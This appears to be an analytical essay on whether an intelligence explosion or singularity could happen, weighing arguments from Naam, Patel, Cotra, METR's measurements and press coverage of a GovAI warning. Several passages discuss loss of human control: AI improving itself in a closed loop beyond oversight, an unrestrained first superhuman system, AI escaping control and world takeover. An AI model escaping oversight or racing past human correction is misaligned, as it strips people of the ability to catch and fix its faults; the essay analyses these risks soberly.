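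The allowance is only a guess, and no amount of thinking would be enough in a field where experiments set a firm limit. Averaging across fields also requires a way to compare them. Three centuries of progress in mathematics would probably change most people's lives less than fifty years of progress in medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, but their estimate assumes that AI will first match all human research effort, which they expect within two decades.

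To show what such a pace would mean, they imagine the past century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

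All of this matters only because human thinking and institutions would speed up much less than technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the result to living through the last century at its actual pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### Is an explosion the right thing to worry about?

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) suggests that it may not. He says that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco and on technology blogs is about whether recursive self-improvement is near, and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He has become increasingly sceptical that this is the right discussion to have.

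Smith summarises the arguments on both sides. Ramez Naam thinks an explosion isn't imminent, because AI can automate only short pieces of research and faster progress will take exponentially more computing and money. Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI could master AI research as suddenly as it mastered mathematics, because the two fields are similar enough.

Knowing which side is right would not tell us how dangerous AI is, which supports Smith's doubt. If Naam is right, AI could still speed up research tenfold over a longer period. An AI system that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if AI never improves again, so it would be a mistake to conclude that AI is safe because there will be no intelligence explosion.

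The main reply is that the pace of progress determines how much people can correct. If it takes two years to notice, understand and fix a fault in AI systems, then at today's pace AI will be two years more advanced by the time the fix is ready. At ten times that pace, AI will have made twenty years of progress by today's standard, and the fix may no longer work. Any large increase in pace would make this problem worse, so it makes sense to worry about speed whether or not the growth counts as an explosion.

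The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan focuses on whether people still take part in research. He expects them to keep doing the work that is hard to specify, even when AI can do every well-defined task. This will slow research down, but Narayanan thinks this is good because it gives people opportunities to oversee the AI. They could lose that oversight if AI improved itself in a fully closed loop. He thinks such a loop would be a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing used. People could lose control of it even if its returns diminished and it never produced an explosion.

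### A decisive lead for the first developer

Ord expects faster progress to widen the gap between the leading AI system and a rival a few months behind. The size of this effect depends on the shape of the growth curve. Suppose the rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, three months later:

| How capability grows | Leader's capability compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | always 1.8 times |
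| The same path, ten times as fast | always 316 times |
| Hyperbolically, as 1/(1 - t), with t in years | 1.5 times after six months, 24 times four days before the singularity |
| Any of these, but with a ceiling | back to 1 once both reach the ceiling |

Even with a gap of 316 times, the rival needs only three months to get everything the leader has now. To make the lead decisive, the leader has to use those months to stop the rival or gain some lasting advantage. That may be difficult if the rival can steal the leader's methods, if a government intervenes, or if the plan requires factories or weapons that take longer than three months to build.

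Being first may also matter because, as Chalmers points out, the first AI system above the human level would have no equals to restrain it, whereas later ones might be subject to control by other systems. But a developer could also gain a decisive lead even if progress is slow, for example by controlling the supply of advanced chips. None of the three claims is necessary or sufficient for a decisive lead.

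### Following and predicting events

People may be unable to follow events just because they happen too fast. Hutter's outsiders, for example, would fall behind the insiders even if the insiders were no more intelligent. This applies to what AI systems think and say to one another. People could follow the construction of a power station much more easily, because concrete would still take weeks to harden.

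Predicting what a superintelligence would do is a separate problem, because the difficulty comes from a difference in intelligence, however long that difference took to develop. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) compares people wondering what a superintelligence would do to ants wondering, five million years ago, what humans might do to their anthills. Slowing everything down wouldn't help the ants predict what humans would do.

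Even a large difference in intelligence leaves some things predictable. A beginner can't predict a chess champion's moves but can be fairly sure of losing. Similarly, people who know an AI system's goal may be able to predict that it will achieve that goal without knowing how. They can also be confident that it won't send a signal faster than light. Hutter expects a society near the singularity to become incomprehensible to present-day humans but thinks we can perhaps still predict some of its general features.

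Unpredictability does not require superhuman AI either. Wars and financial crises regularly surprise experts, and rapid technological change of any kind would probably bring more surprises.

### What even infinite computing could not do

An AI system with unlimited computing power and the best possible algorithms could find the perfect move in any chess position and work out everything its data implies. Ord and Genewein et al. agree that such a system would still not be omniscient or omnipotent.

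A superhuman AI system might lack the data it needed to answer a question. If a letter burned in 1850 and nobody remembered or recorded what it said, the surviving evidence might fit thousands of possible texts equally well. With more computing power, the system could list all of them and estimate their probabilities, but it couldn't find out which one was real.

New data can take a long time to collect. Simulations can replace many experiments if the AI system knows the relevant laws and the starting conditions, so unlimited computing would be very useful in chemistry. But to simulate how a new drug will affect a patient over ten years, the system would need an extremely detailed description of the patient's body and everything that will happen to it. Without that description, the system might have to give the patient the drug and observe the effects for ten years.

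In chaotic systems, small gaps in knowledge grow. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements 1,000 times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and measurements a million times as accurate by about 40. Extra computing would not extend it at all once the calculations were exact, because the remaining errors would come from the measurements.

Other people can also be unpredictable. If you choose rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die, even a perfect player wins only a third of games on average. Ord adds that an optimal reasoner can lose a game that is unfair from the start. It would lose at chess to any competent amateur if it had only a king against a king and queen.

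Unlimited computing would remove some of the other limits that Genewein and colleagues list. Some problems require too many steps for any ordinary computer once they get large enough, and no ordinary program can determine in every case whether another program will ever stop. A machine that could complete infinitely many steps in a finite time could solve both kinds of problem by working through every possibility or step. But physics probably rules out such a machine, so a real superintelligence would still face these limits.

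Finally, a superhuman AI would need time, energy and materials to act. It might design a bridge in a second, but people or machines would still have to build the bridge.

These limits show that AI could not do everything, but they rarely settle whether it could do a particular thing. Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to infer from them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state.

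## How has confusing the three claims distorted debate?

Nothing physical can grow without limit, which rules out an intelligence singularity. It would rule out an intelligence explosion only if the limit were close to the human level. Sceptics sometimes overlook this and conclude from the existence of a limit that there will be no explosion.

Walsh came close to this argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, where one of his objections was that the laws of physics limit any thinking machine. But he expected AI to surpass people, and he added that an electronic machine's limits are probably well beyond those of the human brain. The fairest reading is that he was arguing only against runaway growth, so anyone who cites him against superhuman AI is misreading him.

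Nor does a ban on infinity rule out growth faster than exponential, which, as Ord shows, need not become infinite.

François Chollet's 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* argued that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks and diminishing returns, so in practice their improvement is steady or S-shaped. This argument does not make the mistake that the title suggests. Chollet pointed to science, where progress has been roughly steady although the resources going into it have grown exponentially. Yudkowsky soon replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

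Chollet's argument is about pace, so it is relevant to an explosion, but it doesn't justify the word "impossibility". An S-shaped curve can climb steeply and level off far above where it started, and we can't infer from the record of human science what happens when each discovery also multiplies the number of scientists.

### A billion times human intelligence

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted that the non-biological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote the book. To get that figure, he estimated that one brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform 10^26. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, and annual spending on computing to be about $1 trillion, enough to buy that capacity a billion times over.

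The billion is therefore a ratio of computing resources. If each doubling of computing added one point of ability, as in an earlier example, a billionfold increase would add thirty points. Other conversions would give very different results, and we can't determine which is right from a trend in the price of computing.

Kurzweil knew that hardware alone wouldn't produce human-level intelligence. He expected researchers to find the necessary software by studying the brain in detail, and machines to reach the human level by 2029. His forecast about computing supports one about intelligence only with this assumption about software, which needs its own evidence. The models people can run on an Nvidia H100 are far more capable today than in 2022, although the chip performs no more operations per second.

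In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) objects to putting any number on intelligence. The psychologist Edwin Boring conceded in 1923 that, for the purposes of measurement, "Intelligence is what the tests test." Legg and Hutter collected about seventy definitions from experts, and no two quite agreed. Brock concludes that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts.

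This is a good objection to "a billion times", and an even better one to infinite intelligence. It is a weaker objection to the idea of an explosion, because we only have to compare the performance of AI and human experts to say that AI will outperform any team of them at almost everything.

Brock's chief example is *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This at least makes explicit how resources convert into intelligence, and the gain is surprisingly modest. If resources grow tenfold every year, intelligence rises by only a constant amount each year. Altman's more dramatic observation is that the economic value of linearly increasing intelligence grows faster than exponentially. Resources, intelligence and value therefore follow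 three different curves in the essay, and a reader who calls all of them "AI progress" could quote Altman in support of very different growth rates.

### Three months to make a chip

Treating computing as intelligence can also make sceptics too confident, because it implies that more intelligence always requires better chips, and so that the end of Moore's law would rule out an explosion. A slowdown in chip improvement is good evidence against a speed explosion, but a software intelligence explosion would run on existing chips. The slowdown would affect it only if research needed more and more computing for experiments.

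The programmer George Hotz, who blogs as geohot, makes a related argument about manufacturing. He once expected AI to improve itself in a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap to overwhelming capability, but then he started building hardware for a living. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, geohot (2026) lists what goes wrong: a supplier sends the wrong part, a chip warps in the oven, a component fails after 20 minutes. However fast anyone thinks, a boat from China still takes three weeks and a chip takes three months to make.

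These delays limit how quickly AI could get more hardware or rebuild the physical world, but not how quickly it could find better algorithms on computers that are already running. But Hotz is also arguing against the idea that AI will take over the world, and "You cannot take over the world with tokens" is a relevant reply to anyone who thinks intelligence alone would be enough for that. The remaining disagreement is about how much software could achieve before it needed factories. Hotz still thinks machines, or some hybrid of humans and machines, will probably succeed humanity in the long run.

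### A gentle singularity

In June 2025 Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, so the metaphor suggests that we have already passed some special point.

The essay also describes progress as one smooth exponential curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That description is correct, but every stretch of an exponential curve has the same shape, so the curve has no event horizon and no date at which a takeoff starts. A hyperbolic curve does have a special date, but Altman doesn't predict one.

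In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman used "singularity" in what Chalmers called the loose sense, as readers should gather from the word "gentle". Anyone who objects that infinite growth is impossible is therefore answering a claim he didn't make. The title also misleads readers who take it to mean that a runaway process has begun.

Altman's essay still makes some real claims about feedback if the word "singularity" is removed. He wrote that AI already helps scientists do AI research, and called this a larval form of recursive self-improvement. He also expected robots to help build more robots and data centres. People can test these claims by measuring how much AI speeds up the research and how much robots speed up the building, and the two results could easily differ.

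### Naam's missing explosion

The writer Ramez Naam has been arguing against a sudden takeoff for more than a decade. By early 2014 he had written two guest posts for the novelist Charlie Stross. One title, *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, concerns the date of the singularity, and the other, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, concerns the pace of takeoff. Hertling (2014) offered what he called a slight rebuttal in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*. He compared the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying factors that nobody knows precisely.

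In September 2026, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

A much simpler model than Naam's shows the effect of such a shortfall. Suppose every improvement in AI helps to produce another one a fifth as large. An initial improvement of 1 then leads to 0.2, which leads to 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25. The loop makes progress 25% greater than it would otherwise be, but it dies out unless something else keeps producing improvements. If the loop were five times as strong, every improvement would produce another of the same size, and the chain would never end. If each improvement instead produced one a tenth as large, the total would be 1.11, and the loop would have to be ten times as strong to continue forever.

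So Naam's estimate is about feedback and leaves the pace of progress open. More chips, money and people can drive fast progress even if the feedback loop is weak, and Naam expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" compared with almost any other technology. His argument also isn't about infinite growth. Even if he is wrong about the loop, an intelligence singularity would still require generation times to shrink towards zero.

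Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, introduced it as an argument against a "fast takeoff" that would create a technological singularity. He also said there that the AI of 2040 would look godlike whether or not there was an explosion in 2027. By Hutter's definition, godlike AI within fourteen years could well be an intelligence explosion, yet Smith called himself agnostic about whether one would happen. He can hold both views because by "explosion" he means something much faster. In November he described Good's explosion as AI becoming godlike almost instantly after passing some threshold, but Good never said how long it would take. Adding "instantly" makes the idea much easier to doubt, and a reader who is then told that there will be no intelligence explosion may expect AI to stay near the human level.

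### The replies to Naam

Naam supported his main estimate partly by arguing that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. Six weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Naam's argument was reasonable at the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks that reading became untenable once models that Anthropic had not released were included. But the acceleration doesn't refute Naam's main estimate, because even a loop too weak to sustain itself speeds up progress while AI is taking over more of the work.

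The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Smith summarises, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

A rise in the labour that research requires can't by itself settle whether an explosion will happen. Under the GovAI paper's central estimates, each doubling of efficiency needs about 65% more research labour than the one before if it is to take the same time. Progress still accelerates, because each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. To stop an explosion, the labour needed would have to rise faster than the workforce. Efficiency gains never multiplied human researchers in this way, so research spending could rise steeply while progress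 only kept a steady pace.

Dwarkesh Patel's case for an explosion is mostly about a different step. He argues that AI will master AI research as it mastered mathematics, because researchers can check the results and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. He says today's systems already work at about ten times human speed and would work around the clock. This is a stronger reason to expect AI to do the research soon than to expect the research to keep producing gains, which Naam doubts. The two could agree that AI will be the world's best AI researcher by 2030 and still disagree about whether an explosion would follow.

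Patel's critics have mixed up the steps too. A reader named Jim said he used AI every day in his job and wasn't seeing anything like what Patel described, and asked whether Patel had a real job that involved doing the same. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied that he had long argued that current models are less productive because they can't learn on the job as people do. Jim's experience is evidence about how useful AI is in ordinary work now, but it is much weaker evidence about AI research, where tasks are unusually easy to check.

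In his sequel, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that using more computing to run large numbers of agents in parallel will make AI dramatically more capable. If he is right, a speed explosion that only added more agents might not produce an intelligence explosion, though better algorithms still could.

Much of this debate is harder to follow because people use "recursive self-improvement" in two senses. Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, which has already begun. Others mean only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, which may never happen. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) avoided the problem by arguing, six months before Naam, that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff. Lambert still expected a year or more of rapid progress.

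### From twice as fast to superintelligence within a year

The day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Cotra (2026) worked out its possible implications in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The most alarming result, carefully stated as a conditional in the subtitle, is that if acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

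Cotra starts by estimating how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, and only algorithms have sped up. For total progress to double from two units to four, algorithms must now contribute three units, which means they are improving three times as fast as before. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

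Researchers also need computing for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and experimental computing stays the same, tripling output takes nine times as much labour, which gives a range of four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra settles on about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

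Cotra compares this to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. The pace of AI progress only doubled, but it's easy to mistake the tenfold figure for that pace. Sceptics can also use the gap between the two numbers to argue that labour has strongly diminishing returns, if it takes ten times as much to make progress twice as fast.

The inference from a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year requires two more premises. The first, which Cotra states, is that acceleration compounds. The table shows four simple possibilities, each starting from twice the old pace, with results given in years of progress at the old pace. None of the rows is Cotra's own model.

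| What happens to the pace | Progress after one year | Progress after two years |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at twice the old pace | 2 | 4 |
| It rises to three times, then four | 2.5 | 6 |
| It doubles every year | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| It doubles with every two years' worth of progress | 3.4 | infinite after 17 months |

All four rows start from the measured doubling, so it can't be used to choose between them. The last row leads to a singularity, yet after a year it is ahead of the first by less than a year and a half of ordinary progress.

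The second premise concerns how much more progress superintelligence requires. In the last row, superintelligence could arrive within a year only if 3.4 years of progress at the old pace were enough, or if the compounding were steeper. METR's measurement can't settle this either, because nobody knows what score on a capability index corresponds to superintelligence.

More cautious readings also depend on assumptions. Someone who expects the pace to stay at twice the old rate has to assume that AI's help will stop growing, or that research will get harder just fast enough to cancel out that growth. Someone who expects the pace to fall back has to assume that most of the gain was a single jump. Mowshowitz, who thinks the naive extrapolation may well be right, says the estimates could be wrong, a bottleneck could appear, or the results could matter less than people expect.

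Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions the measurement itself. He describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors, notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and points out that the company redacted the most useful evidence. These are good reasons for outsiders to want the data. They are also reasons to doubt the figure of two, but the argument about compounding would be just as open if everyone accepted that figure.

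Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, a model meets it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. A company could cross this threshold and then stay at twice the old pace for ten years, so crossing it would not mean that an intelligence explosion had begun.

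### What the press made of the GovAI warning

In a warning published in September 2026, Chan, Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors defined an intelligence explosion by its pace, as years of AI progress happening in months or less. GovAI says superintelligence might rapidly follow, and presents human loss of control as a further risk. The paper says only that automating AI research "could" cause all this.

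Reporters mostly kept the paper's definition. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, gave it accurately for The Next Web and kept the word "could". Axios was less consistent. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, wrote that a year's advances might take weeks, which fits the paper, but also that AI models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an explosion. A few paragraphs later, Olson reported that the researchers considered an explosion far from certain and listed what could prevent it, but readers who stopped before then would have come away thinking the researchers were predicting one.

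The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn quoted the paper's most striking number. According to 董's summary in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a year of today's progress will take only five weeks once AI research is fully automated. The article itself adds that returns to research would have to stay about as high as in the past, and that reaching this pace would take about a year and a half. Without those details, the pace reached at the end of a calculated acceleration looks like the immediate result of automation.

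Other reports changed the emphasis from speed to control. The Greek site ENIKOS called the explosion "uncontrolled" in the headline of *«Νονοί» της ΑΙ προειδοποιούν για ανεξέλεγκτη «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), although its summary still described years of progress compressed into months. In South Korea, 정 (2026) opened *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* with the possible extinction of humanity and only then gave the definition, also correctly. That article reported as the researchers' own judgement that AI could do most months-long AI research projects within two years, whereas Stan described the same forecast as tentative extrapolation.

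The biggest shift came in another Korean report, 김 (2026), *“AI 지능 폭발 통제 못하면 인류 멸망” vs “AI는 폭주 안한다”* ("If we can't control an AI intelligence explosion, humanity will perish" vs "AI does not run wild"), which contrasted the paper with remarks by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. Huang was denying that AI will get out of control, so he was not addressing the claim that AI progress might become ten times as fast. Research could speed up that much even if AI stayed perfectly obedient, and an AI system could escape control without any change in the pace of research. A reader could easily think that Huang had disputed the intelligence explosion itself, when the two sides disagreed mainly about one of its possible consequences.

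### Four questions to ask

Four questions expose most of these confusions:

- What is growing?
- On what scale?
- Through which loop?
- Up to what limit?

AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Some people see this widely quoted increase as the start of an intelligence explosion.

The growth was in a share of the code, which measures neither computing nor intelligence. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one, having grown more than tenfold, can grow by at most another quarter. The same limit applies to the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI does with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% to 26% in five months. If it had kept growing exponentially at that rate, it would have passed 100% in about two more months. Mowshowitz reports a more sensible extrapolation of that figure by the writer Benjamin Todd,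 in which AI is close to doing all of the research by the end of 2027.

In the software loop, AI helps to write the next AI. The share of code that AI writes can't show how strong that loop is, because it doesn't measure how much better the next AI becomes. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes how observers interpret the same kind of evidence in opposite ways. To some, researchers using AI looks like the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while to others it looks more like the switch from machine code to modern programming languages. After that switch, programs called compilers came to write almost all of the world's machine code, and decades later there has been no intelligence explosion.
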